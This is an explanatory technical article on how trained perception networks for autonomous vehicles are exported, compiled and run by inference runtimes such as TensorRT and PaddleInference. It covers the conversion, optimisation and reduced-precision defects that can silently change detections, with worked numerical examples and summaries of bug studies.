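# Bugs in deep-learning compilers and inference runtimes in autonomous vehicles

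## How a trained network is made to run on a vehicle

An automated vehicle detects the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it with neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights. Developers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch or PaddlePaddle, running it on labelled recordings and adjusting the weights until its outputs match the labels. The vehicle usually runs the trained network in different software. A deep-learning compiler turns the network into optimised code, or an execution plan, for a particular chip. An inference runtime then loads the result on the vehicle, manages its memory and runs it on every sensor frame ("inference" means computing an output for new input after training). Compilers and runtimes contain bugs, which can stop the vehicle's perception, delay it or change its output even when the network itself is sound.

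Most public knowledge of compiler and runtime bugs in autonomous vehicles comes from two open-source driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware. Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) chose these systems for *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* because both aim at driving without an attentive human and keep long public records of reported problems. Apollo runs its networks with PaddlePaddle's PaddleInference and Autoware uses NVIDIA's TensorRT, each of which combines a compiler and a runtime. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Scalpel*.

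Commercial fleets are harder to study because they often rely on proprietary compilers, and the bug records stay inside the company. Qualcomm's model card for *CenterPoint*, a common LiDAR detector, describes compiling it with the company's own tools. NVIDIA, however, published a list of fixed issues with version 8.6.12 of TensorRT for DRIVE OS, its operating system for vehicles. The list gives a reference number, a module and a description for each issue, but not whether the fault ever occurred in a car on the road.

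### From the training framework to an exchange file

Autoware's TransFusion detector is a convenient example because its developers publish most of the procedure for building it. It takes a cloud of three-dimensional points from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and outputs boxes around cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians up to about 92 metres away. According to Autoware Foundation's *TransFusion for Autoware (lidar_transfusion)*, the developers trained it in MMDetection3D, a toolkit that runs on PyTorch. They trained an earlier release with 50 passes over about 11,000 LiDAR frames. The table shows the whole chain of steps for a detector of this kind. In the table and below, a tensor is an array of numbers with several dimensions.

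| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Labelled recordings | A network with its weights | Developer's office |
| Export | The trained network | A file in an exchange format | Developer's office |
| Import and graph optimisation | The exchange file | A shorter chain of operators | Office or vehicle computer |
| Choice of precision and kernels, memory planning | The shorter chain, sometimes with sample inputs | An engine for one type of chip | Office or vehicle computer |
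| Loading | The engine | Weights and working memory on the chip | Vehicle, at start-up |
| Pre-processing | Raw points or images | Input tensors | Vehicle, every frame |
| Inference | Input tensors | Raw scores and box coordinates | Vehicle, every frame |
| Decoding | Raw scores and coordinates | A list of boxes | Vehicle, every frame |
| Tracking, prediction, planning, control | Boxes from successive frames | Steering, throttle and braking | Vehicle, continuously |

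The usual exchange format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange). An ONNX file holds the weights and a fixed graph of operators, the single steps of a network's computation, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues (2025) preferred ONNX for *MLPerf Automotive*, an industry benchmark for the speed of in-vehicle networks, because it is not tied to one maker's hardware and chip suppliers can more easily translate a fixed graph into their own internal form. They also warn that public PyTorch models do not always convert easily. A PyTorch network is ordinary program code that can include loops and branches, and export has to convert this code into one fixed graph.

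The exported file leaves out some of the code needed to run the network. Before TransFusion can run, a program has to merge several LiDAR sweeps and sort the points into cells (voxelisation). The cells are columns 0.24 metres square and 10 metres high, in a grid of 768 by 768, and the network accepts at most 60,000 occupied cells. Autoware does this in the program around the network, which also cleans up the boxes afterwards. The export tool in MMDeploy's *MMDetection3d Deployment* also leaves voxelisation and post-processing out of the ONNX file, so the user must rewrite them from the Python original. The vehicle therefore runs second implementations of both the network and the code that prepares its input.

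Ease of conversion also influences which networks are used on vehicles. *SPARK* (2026), a study of perception for autonomous racing, notes that PointPillars, a LiDAR detector with a simple, dense structure, converts well and can reach 100 frames per second on small grids. It also notes that networks that use sparse operators to skip empty space are difficult to deploy through ONNX and TensorRT.

Camera networks go through the same process. Autoware Foundation's *METEOR for Autoware (meteor)* describes a research network, not cleared for control on public roads, that takes eight camera images per frame. Its 420 weight tensors are byte-for-byte identical in the PyTorch original and the ONNX file. However, the developers removed the network's memory of earlier frames at export, so the computation differs slightly. Comparing weights is therefore a useful but limited check on an export.

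### Building the engine

A TensorRT component called the builder turns the ONNX file into an engine, also known as a plan. The developer marks which tensors are inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's *TensorRT Capabilities* explains that the builder may remove any other value the outputs do not need. It also drops computations that have no effect, computes constants in advance, and reorders and merges operators. These changes, called graph optimisation, are meant to make the network faster without changing its results.

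A standard case is a convolution followed by batch normalisation, a step that rescales the result with stored statistics. Write the convolution as Wx + b, where x is the input and W and b are weights. Batch normalisation subtracts a mean μ, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by γ and adds β:

y = γ(Wx + b − μ)/σ + β

After training, everything except x is constant, so the compiler can calculate W′ = γW/σ and b′ = γ(b − μ)/σ + β once, at build time. The vehicle then computes only y = W′x + b′. Replacing two operators with one reduces computation and gives the same result in exact arithmetic, but any mistake in the merging rule changes every output of that layer.

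PaddleInference organises the same kind of work as a series of named passes. Developers can delete a single pass, which helps when they suspect it has a bug. PaddlePaddle's *设置模型优化方法* ("Setting model optimisation methods") gives the example of deleting a pass that fuses the steps of a fully connected layer. PaddleInference can also hand part of a network to TensorRT, so the network may go through two optimisers. PaddleInference scans the graph for groups of operators that TensorRT supports, replaces each sufficiently large group with a single TensorRT node and runs the rest natively, according to PaddlePaddle's *Use Paddle-TensorRT Library for inference*.

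Trained networks normally store their numbers in 32-bit floating point (FP32). On the vehicle, 16-bit floating point (FP16) is common, and it is the default for TransFusion. Quantisation stores and computes values in even fewer bits, typically as 8-bit integers (INT8). An 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values, so the compiler needs the range of each operator's values. PaddlePaddle's recipe runs about 500 real inputs through the network and records the ranges in a calibration table. Developers can also mix precisions. In Autoware's *tensorrt vad*, a driving network for use in simulation only, image feature extraction runs in FP16 and the planning parts run in FP32.

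For each operator, the builder then picks a kernel, a low-level function that carries out the operator on the GPU (the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic). Several kernels usually exist for the same operator, with different data layouts. The builder times them on the actual chip and looks for the fastest overall schedule, including the time needed to convert between layouts. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, two builds of the same network can end up with different kernels, because other work on the GPU or a change in clock speed can affect the timings. Developers who want repeatable builds can reuse a saved timing cache so that the builder picks the same kernels.

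The last step is planning memory use. Intermediate results take up space only until the next operators have used them, so TensorRT lets results that are not needed at the same time share one block. It also places scratch data in unused parts of that memory where it can. The total for both is at least the memory for intermediate results and at most that amount plus the largest scratch requirement.

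By default, an engine works only with the TensorRT version and GPU model that produced it, and TensorRT rejects an incompatible engine when a program tries to load it. Autoware therefore distributes the ONNX file and builds the engine locally, either on first launch or earlier on command, so part of the compiler's work may happen on the computer in the car. Building the engine takes about ten minutes for METEOR on a workstation. In *Jetson-ORB-SLAM3* (2026), a localisation system for NVIDIA's small embedded Jetson computers, it took about 30 seconds for an image network, but a build through the ONNX Runtime library, which ran each time the program started, had not finished after hours.

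### Frame by frame on the road

When the vehicle starts, the runtime loads the engine, copies the weights into the GPU's memory and creates an execution context, which holds the working state. The program then repeatedly fills the input buffers, queues the kernels on the GPU and waits for the result. TransFusion outputs 500 candidate boxes with scores. The surrounding program discards low-scoring boxes, removes duplicates that cover the same object and adjusts the headings.

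Tracking then links the boxes from one frame to the next. Apollo's *Lidar Perception* documents an older release of Apollo in which a fusion component combines the tracked LiDAR obstacles with obstacles from cameras and radar. Prediction estimates where each obstacle will move, planning calculates a trajectory around them, and control converts the trajectory into steering and throttle. The planner works from obstacles and their predicted paths, not from raw sensor data. If the runtime has lost a box and no other sensor supplies it, the planner's input is the same as it would be if that stretch of road were empty.

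### Why developers accept a second implementation

PyTorch can run on a vehicle's computer, but it is often too slow and uses too much power. Shojaei and colleagues report that automotive chips draw tens to hundreds of watts, much less than a server. They also report that the unoptimised reference versions of two older camera networks, run on 8-megapixel images, were ten to a hundred times too slow for real-time driving, even on a data-centre GPU.

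Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) at TIER IV, a Japanese company that develops Autoware, compared PyTorch and TensorRT for several detectors in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*. For the LiDAR detector CenterPoint, TensorRT cut the time per frame from 80 to 10 milliseconds on one desktop GPU and from 197 to 33 on a cheaper one. The times are based partly on other groups' papers and on NVIDIA's code, so the ratios are perhaps best read as approximate. The paper scored each detector against the positions objects would have reached by the time inference finished, x + vΔt for an object at x with velocity v and a delay of Δt. A car at 15 metres per second moves 1.2 metres in 80 milliseconds and 15 centimetres in 10. On the faster GPU, TensorRT raised CenterPoint's delay-adjusted accuracy from 46.7 to 56.2 on a scale of 100, close to the 56.3 it scores when delay is ignored.

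A cleaner comparison comes from agriculture. In *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture*, Dimitrovski, Spasev and colleagues (2026) ran a fruit detector on a single embedded chip, the Jetson Orin Nano Super. The detector used roughly 64 to 66% less energy with TensorRT in FP16 than with PyTorch in FP32, and its accuracy score fell by at most 0.0054 on a scale from 0 to 1.

TensorRT does not always bring a large gain. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of traffic-sign recognition on similar hardware, it raised the speed of the whole pipeline by only 9.8%, from 31.63 to 34.72 frames per second, and lowered classification precision by about three percentage points. The study kept PyTorch for its main results. Still, optimisation is becoming more important as driving networks grow. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) presents a method for shortening the computation in large networks that turn camera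 images directly into a driving path. The method roughly halved the delay of one such network on a Jetson AGX Orin, but the delay was still 870 milliseconds, and a second network needed 3.7 seconds.

### Why two correct implementations disagree

Even if neither the framework nor the runtime has a bug, their outputs will differ slightly. An FP32 number carries about seven significant digits, and the hardware rounds after nearly every operation, so the order of operations affects the result. For example, adding 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1 from left to right in FP32 gives 1. Adding the last two first gives 0, because FP32 numbers of that size are 8 apart and the 1 is lost in rounding. A convolution adds thousands of products, and different kernels add them in different orders. Merging operators also changes where rounding happens.

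NVIDIA describes the effect on final results as usually very small. Apart from two special layer types, a finished engine gives the same output for the same input in the same environment, although the output can change slightly when the program batches the input with others. Engineers therefore cannot test correctness by requiring exact equality, so they set a tolerance. An inconsistency is a difference between the outputs of the runtime and the training framework, on the same model and input, that exceeds this tolerance. Setting the tolerance takes judgement. A change in the seventh digit is almost always harmless, but if the decoder discards boxes with scores below 0.3, such a change can determine whether it keeps a box that scores close to 0.3.

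### Four kinds of failure

In a crash, the runtime or the program around it terminates improperly. Perception from that network stops, and the failure is at least visible.

A missed deadline is a result that arrives too late for the vehicle to use. The result may still be correct, so a test that only compares numbers will not catch the delay. In the extreme case, a hang, the process keeps running but no longer responds.

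Floating-point arithmetic returns NaN ("not a number") for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. Most later calculations that use a NaN also return NaN. Any ordering comparison with NaN is false, so a box whose score is NaN fails the test "score above 0.3" and is dropped from the list without an error message. Checking for NaN takes little computation, but a developer has to add the check.

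A silent inconsistency is the hardest failure to notice, because the runtime returns ordinary-looking numbers on time, but they differ from the training framework's by more than the tolerance. It is one form of silent error, which is a wrong output with no crash or message. Zou and colleagues found crashes, NaNs and inconsistencies in the runtimes of both Apollo and Autoware, in tests with specially generated networks rather than on the road.

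None of these symptoms proves by itself that the runtime is at fault, since a badly trained network also misses pedestrians and a failing memory chip also corrupts numbers. To separate the causes, engineers replay the recorded sensor frame in the training framework. If the framework misses the same pedestrian, the problem is in the network or its training data. If only the vehicle's version misses the pedestrian, engineers suspect the export, the compiler, the runtime or the rewritten pre-processing. Checking whether the failure repeats helps them identify hardware faults. A bug in code is a systematic fault, which recurs whenever its trigger recurs on any machine running the same code, whereas a random hardware fault affects one machine and may never recur.

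If each car builds its own engine and the builder picks kernels by timing them, two cars with identical hardware and files may run different kernels. A bug in one kernel could then affect only one of the cars, and engineers could easily mistake it for broken hardware unless they compare the engines as well as the chips.

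## Defects in model conversion and graph optimisation

A mistake in export, import or graph optimisation affects every car that uses the same network file and software version, whereas a faulty kernel may affect only some of the cars that build their own inference engines. Export and import need a correct translation rule for every operator, and each optimisation needs a condition that limits it to cases where the result stays the same. Most of the defects below come from a wrong or missing rule, or from a condition that is too loose.

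Jajal and Kocinare (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, studied 200 reported issues in converters from PyTorch and TensorFlow to ONNX. About 75% of the defects were in the stage that translates individual operators. In a third of the reported failures, the converted network no longer computed the same thing as the original. The causes of these failures were hard to establish, although the affected networks tended to share sequences of operators.

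### When a defect becomes visible

*XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) ranks the failures of XLA, Google's compiler for its own AI chips, by how hard they are to find. A crash during compilation is the easiest, because the error message points to the part of the compiler that failed. A crash or hang at run time is harder, because engineers must run the program on the real chip to see it. A silent error is the hardest, because engineers also need a second result they trust for comparison.

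Autoware may build its engine in the car, so a "build-time" failure can also occur there. The table lists the usual outcome of each kind of defect.

| Defect | What goes wrong | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operator | The software has no rule for an operator or number format | Build fails; silent if the software skips the operator |
| Different defaults or versions | Two programs read the same operator differently | Silent when the output shape stays the same |
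| Wrong shape inference | The compiler calculates the wrong size for a result | Build fails; may fail on the vehicle if sizes vary between frames |
| Wrong fusion | A merged kernel does not match the separate operators | Often silent |
| Illegal simplification | A rewrite changes the result for some inputs | Build fails or silent |
| Layout error | An operator reads values in the wrong order | Build fails or silent |
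| Needed data discarded | The software removes a step that affects the result | Silent |

### Operators that do not translate cleanly

A missing operator is usually easy to notice. In *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 generated programs through ONNX Runtime and got 276 crash reports. Of these, 272 occurred because ONNX Runtime had no 64-bit version of Erf, a mathematical function that many transformer networks use. A developer who sees the error that the operator is not implemented can switch to another number format.

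Partial support for an operator is more dangerous than none. *NNSmith* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes a case involving Clip, an operator that limits values to a range. Version 11 of the ONNX standard does not allow Clip on 32-bit integers, but PyTorch's exporter produced a file that used it this way without warning. Most compilers reject the file. TensorRT could accept it, misread the operator's settings and build an engine that returned wrong values. Although the original mistake was in the exporter, a car using this model would have run the faulty engine.

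Version differences can also cause bugs when both programs support the operator. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) reports a bug in TVM, an open-source compiler, caused by inconsistent specifications of the Squeeze operator across versions. Squeeze removes dimensions of length one. In older versions of ONNX, the list of dimensions to remove is a fixed setting, and in newer versions it is an input tensor. The paper also describes a commercial compiler that implemented only the old version of an operator.

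A change to an operator's default can go unnoticed. The Softmax operator turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. By default, it normalised all dimensions after the first together before version 13 of the ONNX standard, but has normalised only along the last dimension since then. Suppose a detector outputs five class scores for each of 500 candidate boxes, and each box's scores should add up to 1. An importer that wrongly applies the old default makes all 2,500 scores add up to 1. The output has the expected shape, so nothing fails. But at most three scores can exceed 0.3, so a decoder with that threshold would keep at most three objects in the whole scene.

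Padding can go wrong in the same way. For a convolution that moves a three-pixel-wide window across a 224-pixel-wide image two pixels at a time, TensorFlow's "same" padding adds one column of zeros on the right. A PyTorch layer with a padding of 1 adds one column on each side. Both give an output 112 values wide, so a test that checks only output shapes would pass, but the windows are one pixel apart. In a network with five such layers in a row, the shifts add up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 pixels of the original image.

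Rounding rules differ too. ONNX's Round operator rounds 2.5 to the nearest even number, 2, while C's standard `round` function returns 3. Negative axis numbers, which count dimensions from the end, can also cause bugs. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in how torch.compile, PyTorch's own compiler, broke down an operator that builds diagonal matrices. Given a negative axis, the compiler put the new dimension in the wrong place and returned wrong values without an error.

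In shape inference, the compiler works out the size of every intermediate result before running the model. This is complicated by the many operators that stretch smaller tensors to match larger ones. Liu and colleagues describe an operator that combines tensors of shapes 1×1, 3×1 and 2. The result should be 3×2, but TVM ignored the last tensor and inferred 3×1, and compilation later failed. In another case, PyTorch's exporter declared a one-dimensional output for a logarithm that should have returned a single number, and the result differed from PyTorch's. A few days after the report, PyTorch's developers found 37 similar bugs.

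The input size of some detectors varies between frames, as TransFusion's does with the number of occupied cells. This creates an extra risk that an incorrect size formula will give the right size for the sample input at build time but the wrong size for a later frame on the road.

### Rewrites that change the result

Most graph optimisations are harmless. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Library Testing*, give the example of a compiler that removes a reshape that has no effect and computes a convolution as a matrix multiplication. Problems start when the compiler applies a rewrite in cases where the rewrite is incorrect.

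Operator fusion causes some of the most serious silent errors. Cano and colleagues describe a Google customer whose evaluation scores dropped by a factor of 100 after an updated compiler merged a convolution with the sum that followed it. The merged kernel processed data in tiles and sometimes returned to the same output tile, so it needed a marker to record whether it had already stored a partial sum there. To save a few bytes, the compiler left out the marker when one loop ran only once. But another loop ran twice, and on its second pass the kernel overwrote the first partial sum instead of adding to it. Partial sums of 0.6 and 0.3, for example, would give 0.3 instead of 0.9. Google's tests had detected the problem a few days earlier, but the team had not yet released a fix.

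Fusion also makes errors harder to investigate. In another case from Cano and colleagues, a program measured rounding error by converting numbers from FP32 to FP16 and back, then subtracting the result from the original. The merged kernel kept everything in 32-bit registers and skipped both conversions, so all 131,072 differences came out as zero. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the program wrote the intermediate values to 16-bit memory, so the rounding returned and the bug disappeared. TensorRT users face a similar difficulty because they have to mark an intermediate value as an output to read it, and this can change which operators the builder merges.

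Algebraic simplification fails when a rule ignores a special case. Liu and colleagues found that TVM simplified

floor((x mod y) / i) × i mod z

to (x mod y) mod z, as though dividing by i and multiplying by i cancelled out. They do not cancel, because the floor discards the remainder. If x mod y is 7, i is 4 and z is 10, the original gives 4 and the simplified version gives 7. A related bug in ONNX Runtime was loud instead. The software correctly rewrote (a·A) × (b·B) as (a·b)·(A × B) for numbers a and b and matrices A and B. However, when B was a 1×1 matrix, it could confuse B with b and produce an illegal multiplication, which stopped the build.

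Some errors occur when the compiler computes constants in advance. One program compiled with Google's compiler truncated 1.75 to the integer 1, converted it back to FP32 and computed a running total, which should have been 1, 2, 3, 4. The compiler compared only the number formats at the start and end, which were both FP32, so it skipped the truncation and produced totals starting 1.75, 3.5. Feng and colleagues found that PyTorch's compiler crashes when it computes the logarithm of a constant zero, which is minus infinity, and then tries to convert the result to an integer.

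NVIDIA's tools may also have this kind of problem. In the forum post *Inconsistent rounding results in __double2int_rn*, a user reports that a function rounded a number slightly above 0.5 differently depending on whether the number was a constant in the code or supplied at run time. The correct answer is 1 in both cases. This is one user's report about NVIDIA's general GPU compiler, not TensorRT.

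A layout change reorders a tensor in memory so that the chip can read it faster. Image tensors are usually stored in the order batch, channel, height, width. TVM can pack the channels in groups of four, and every later operator must then read the data in the new order. Liu and colleagues found seven bugs in this step, in networks that also stretched, summed or sliced tensors. In their worked example, compilation crashed. Layout bugs can also be silent, because the tensor still holds the same number of values and the next operator can run without an error on data in the wrong order. Of the 116 silent bugs in torch.compile that Li and colleagues examined, 14 were layout conflicts. In eight, the compiler changed the layout without checking what the next operator needed, and in six it failed to keep track of the layout.

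Finally, the software may discard something the network needs. Li and colleagues describe cases in which torch.compile classified an absolute-value step on Apple's M4 chips, or a call that set the random seed, as unused and removed it. In four other cases, the compiler silently skipped an unsupported call instead of handing it back to ordinary PyTorch.

Export can lose parts of a network in a similar way. PyTorch's older ONNX exporter runs the network once on a sample input and records each operator executed. If the code has a separate branch for when no earlier frame is available, and the developer exports with a single frame, the exporter records only that branch. The exported network then always ignores earlier frames, even though its weights are intact and its output has the right shape.

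### The floor of a softmax sum

Some disagreements remain even when the compiler's simplification is mathematically correct. Feng and colleagues reported a small example to PyTorch's developers, who confirmed it as a bug. The program applies softmax to a list of numbers, adds up the results and rounds the total down:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + … + exp(xₙ))

y = floor(p₁ + … + pₙ)

In exact arithmetic the p values add up to 1, so y, the floor of their sum, is 1. A computer rounds each value first. With three equal inputs on a machine that keeps three decimal digits, each p is 0.333, so the sum is 0.999 and y is 0.

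FP32 has the same problem at about the seventh digit. The largest FP32 number below 1 is 1 − 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.99999994, and its floor is 0. With some inputs the total can fall just short of 1. Three equal inputs give exactly 1, because 1/3 rounds slightly upwards and the last addition rounds back to 1.

PyTorch's compiler saves work by replacing a softmax followed by a sum over the same axis with the constant 1.0. If a program then takes the floor of the sum, the compiled version always returns 1. Ordinary PyTorch, which runs each operator in turn, can return 0 because rounding can leave the sum slightly below 1. The floor thus turns a difference of about 0.00000006 into a difference of 1. Feng and colleagues count a difference as a possible bug only if it exceeds both 0.001 and 1%, so this one would not count without the floor.

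One view is that the compiled program is right, because the exact answer is 1 and the 0 comes from rounding. Liu and colleagues took this view of a very similar case. For a large input, the sigmoid function (which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1) gave slightly less than 1 before optimisation and exactly 1 after it, so taking the floor gave 0 before and 1 after. They classed the difference as a false alarm caused by a valid optimisation, and they filter out such patterns.

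The opposing view is that a compiler should preserve the program the developer wrote, including its rounding. FP32 arithmetic has precise rules, so the original program has a definite result on a given machine, which is the result the developers tested. Zhang and colleagues define a library bug as a failure to meet expected requirements or specifications. Under that definition, whether a changed result is a bug depends on the compiler's guarantees. PyTorch's developers seem to decide case by case. They confirmed the softmax report but declined to act on another wrong-output report from Feng and colleagues.

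Compiled code can also be less accurate than the original. A post on PyTorch's developer forum, *FMAs (and softmax (and floating point)) considered harmful*, discusses a function that multiplies x by a scale, subtracts the same product and takes the exponential. The result should be exp(0) = 1, which ordinary PyTorch returns, but the compiled version can return infinity. A fused multiply-add instruction multiplies and subtracts with a single rounding at the end, so the compiled program can subtract an unrounded product from a rounded one. For products above about two billion, the difference can be as large as 128. In FP32 the exponential of anything above about 88.7 overflows, so the function can fail even though each instruction follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic.

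Other compilers have the same difficulty. The Futhark language's developers (2024) describe a program that adds n copies of 1/n. Their compiler simplified the sum to 1/n × n, which usually equals exactly 1, while the rounded sum usually does not. They investigated because a researcher noticed the program behaving oddly.

For a vehicle, the most useful reference is the training framework, because developers measured the network's accuracy there. By that standard the compiled softmax program is inconsistent, even though its answer is closer to the mathematical one. The network is also badly designed, because the floor function jumps at exactly the value the sum should have. A correct kernel that adds the numbers in a different order could therefore also change the answer. Switching off the simplification would not guarantee agreement. In the forum thread *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention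 does not return same value as eager*, a user reports that the softmax output itself differs between compiled and ordinary PyTorch. Rounding the sum to the nearest integer, instead of down, would remove the problem in both versions.

A test generator produced the softmax program, and real driving networks are unlikely to contain it. Driving software also uses floors, though, when it sorts LiDAR points into cells. If cells are 0.24 metres wide, the cell number is floor(x / 0.24), and rounding can put a point on a boundary into either neighbouring cell. One misplaced point rarely matters, but it can make an exact comparison of two correct programs' outputs fail.

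### Studies of reported bugs

Researchers have also collected bug reports to see which failures are common. The earliest systematic study, from 2021, examined 603 bugs drawn from 1,361 bug-fixing code changes in three compilers: TVM, Facebook's Glow and Intel's nGraph. Nearly 20% of the bugs involved types, mainly the shape and number format of tensors.

In the same year, Du, Zheng and colleagues read 2,717 closed reports from TVM, Glow, nGraph, PlaidML and Tensor Comprehensions for *An Empirical Study on Common Bugs in Deep Learning Compilers*. Only 17.6% to 31.6% of each compiler's reports, roughly 670 in total, described actual bugs. The rest were mostly questions, feature requests and duplicates, or contained too little information. Du and colleagues sorted the bugs by cause. "Semantic" bugs, meaning code that did not do what its programmer intended, made up 60.8% to 76.7% of each compiler's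 bugs. Incompatibility with a framework, chip or operating system came second in four of the five compilers, at 9.2% to 13.7%. Memory bugs never exceeded 2.5%. The "semantic" category is very broad, though, and includes installation problems as well as wrong weight shapes and missing operators.

These compilers changed quickly. In *深度学习编译器缺陷实证研究* ("An empirical study of deep-learning compiler bugs"), published in the Chinese Journal of Software, Shen and colleagues (2025) note that TVM had merged more than 5,000 code changes in about three years and that work on nGraph had stopped. They therefore collected 613 newer bugs, all fixed after November 2020, from TVM, Glow and Huawei's AKG. They labelled each by hand with its cause, symptom and location, compared the results with the earlier study, and examined the tests that exposed the bugs and the code that fixed them. To try out their findings,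 they built a tool that tests combinations of compiler settings. It found eight more bugs in TVM, seven of which developers confirmed or fixed.

Li and colleagues studied only silent errors in torch.compile. They searched PyTorch's issue tracker for closed reports from April 2023 to April 2025 and found 2,542 that mentioned the compiler. After removing feature requests, crashes, duplicates, unconfirmed reports and cases without a clear cause, they had 116. Of these, 37.9% arose when the compiler broke operators into simpler steps or generated low-level code for them, 33.6% came from memory handling, and 19.8% came from capturing the network's graph.

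In that study, all 23 bugs in the generation of low-level code appeared with a single operator, given extreme values or unusual settings, so testing operators one at a time could have exposed them. But nine of the 21 bugs in breaking down operators appeared only with a particular sequence of operators, such as a matrix multiplication followed by an exponential.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs*, studied TorchDynamo, the part of torch.compile that reads a Python program and turns it into a graph. They selected 123 bugs with linked fixes from closed reports between June 2024 and June 2025. Two language models produced initial labels, and two of the researchers checked them. Crashes accounted for 88 bugs, wrong results for 28 and timeouts for seven. Almost half of the bugs, 57, occurred while TorchDynamo simulated the Python program step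 by step. User-defined classes and containers such as lists were the most common sources of bugs. In one case, the compiled program silently ignored a programmer's definition of equality for a class of objects.

The share of silent errors varies considerably with the way researchers choose their sample, as the table shows.

| Sample | Number of reports or bugs | Share with wrong results |
|---|---|---|
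| TorchDynamo bugs, Yuan and colleagues | 123 | 22.8% |
| Earlier study of compiler bugs, quoted by Li and colleagues | 575 | 26.3% |
| ONNX converter failures, Jajal and Kocinare | 200 | 33% |
| High-priority torch.compile reports, Li and colleagues | 138 | 41.3% |

All four samples consist of bugs that somebody noticed and reported. Yuan and colleagues point out that crashes are easier to detect and report, so the true share of silent errors may well be higher. The last row differs because PyTorch's developers choose which reports get high priority and may favour silent errors for their severity. None of these percentages measures how often a compiled network gives a wrong answer in use.

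Google's results show that the search method strongly affects which bugs are found. Cano and colleagues aimed their automated tests at silent errors, which made up the large majority of the 142 or more bugs that Google fixed as a result. Of the defects, 43% were in the lowest layer, which generates instructions for the chip, and 25% were in the high-level simplifications. Ordinary tests had missed them, although Google's suite contains nearly 200,000 test cases and runs more than a million checks in one full pass. There are far more possible combinations of operators, tile sizes and settings than any fixed suite can cover.

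### What carries over to TensorRT

None of these samples of reported bugs includes TensorRT or PaddleInference. PaddleInference is open source, so researchers could study its bugs in the same way. NVIDIA lists fixed issues in TensorRT, but the main code is closed, so outsiders cannot trace those issues to the code that caused them.

TensorRT translates and rewrites networks in much the same way as these compilers, so it can have the same types of defect. Liu and colleagues found ten bugs in it by testing it with generated networks: two in import, four in optimisation and four that they could not assign to a stage. Bugs in PyTorch's exporter apply in full to TensorRT, because the errors they cause are already in the file it receives. Developers can also use the known trigger conditions to test unusual settings, negative axes and risky operator sequences without seeing any source code.

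The percentages do not apply to other compilers because they depend on each compiler's design, its users and what those users choose to report. In torch.compile, 48 of the 116 silent bugs came from capturing and caching a Python program's graph or from operations that overwrite a tensor in place. A finished ONNX file contains no Python code or in-place operations, so these problems do not affect TensorRT directly. They can still affect the exporter, especially since PyTorch's newer ONNX exporter can use TorchDynamo to capture the network.

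Closed source also limits what a vehicle developer can do about a bug. With PaddleInference, the developer can delete the faulty optimisation pass or correct its code. With TensorRT, the developer can reformulate the network to avoid the faulty rewrite, or report the bug to NVIDIA and wait for a new version. The new version may also change other rewrites, and in Google's case a compiler update introduced the faulty fusion.

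## Numerical errors from reduced precision

A network can give different answers on the vehicle even when the compiler translates every operator correctly, because the vehicle usually computes with fewer bits than the training framework. Using fewer bits saves memory and time. NVIDIA reports that TensorRT ran the networks of Zoox, a robotaxi company, 2 to 6 times faster than TensorFlow in FP32 and 9 to 19 times faster in INT8. But the numbers are coarser and often have a smaller range, and the resulting loss of accuracy varies from almost none to enough to make a network useless. Runtimes also contain bugs in how they handle these formats, which cause symptoms much like those of reduced precision itself.

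### Range and spacing

A floating-point number's exponent bits determine how large it can get, and its mantissa bits determine the gap between neighbouring numbers. This gap doubles at each power of two, so large numbers are further apart than small ones. The 256 values of an 8-bit integer are evenly spaced, and a separate number, the scale, gives the size of one step. The table compares FP32 and INT8 with three other formats that NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* describes.

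| Format | Exponent and mantissa bits | Largest value | Gap just above 1 | Gap near 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 and 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000012 | 0.0000076 |
| TF32 | 8 and 10 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.00098 | 0.0625 |
| BF16 | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.0078 | 0.5 |
| FP16 | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.00098 | 0.0625 |
| INT8 | none | 127 × scale | scale | scale |

Suppose a program stores the distance to a car 90 metres ahead in FP16. Neighbouring FP16 values near 90 are 6.25 centimetres apart, so the stored distance can be off by about 3 centimetres. That hardly matters in a single frame, but if a tracker estimates speed from two frames 0.1 seconds apart, errors in opposite directions can add up to about 6 centimetres, which gives a speed error of about 0.6 metres per second. In FP32, neighbouring values at this distance are less than a hundredth of a millimetre apart.

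An engine described as FP32 may also run partly in TF32, a less precise format, because TensorRT enables TF32 by default. NVIDIA's 2023 DRIVE OS notes list TF32 on its Orin chip for the standard runtime but not for the safety runtime, the version for the safety-certified operating system. The same network may therefore round differently in the two runtimes.

### A score that overflows

Suppose a detector gives a candidate box a raw score of 12 for "pedestrian" and 11 for "cyclist". Softmax turns these into probabilities:

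p(pedestrian) = e¹² / (e¹² + e¹¹) = 162,755 / (162,755 + 59,874) ≈ 0.73

The cyclist gets the remaining 0.27. In FP16, the pedestrian's 162,755 exceeds the largest finite value, 65,504, so the hardware stores infinity and the sum becomes infinite too. The pedestrian's probability is then infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN, and the cyclist's is a finite number divided by infinity, which is 0. Neither passes a decoder's test for a score above 0.3, so the box disappears without an error message. If the decoder instead discarded boxes with a score below 0.3, the NaN box would stay in the list and reach the next program.

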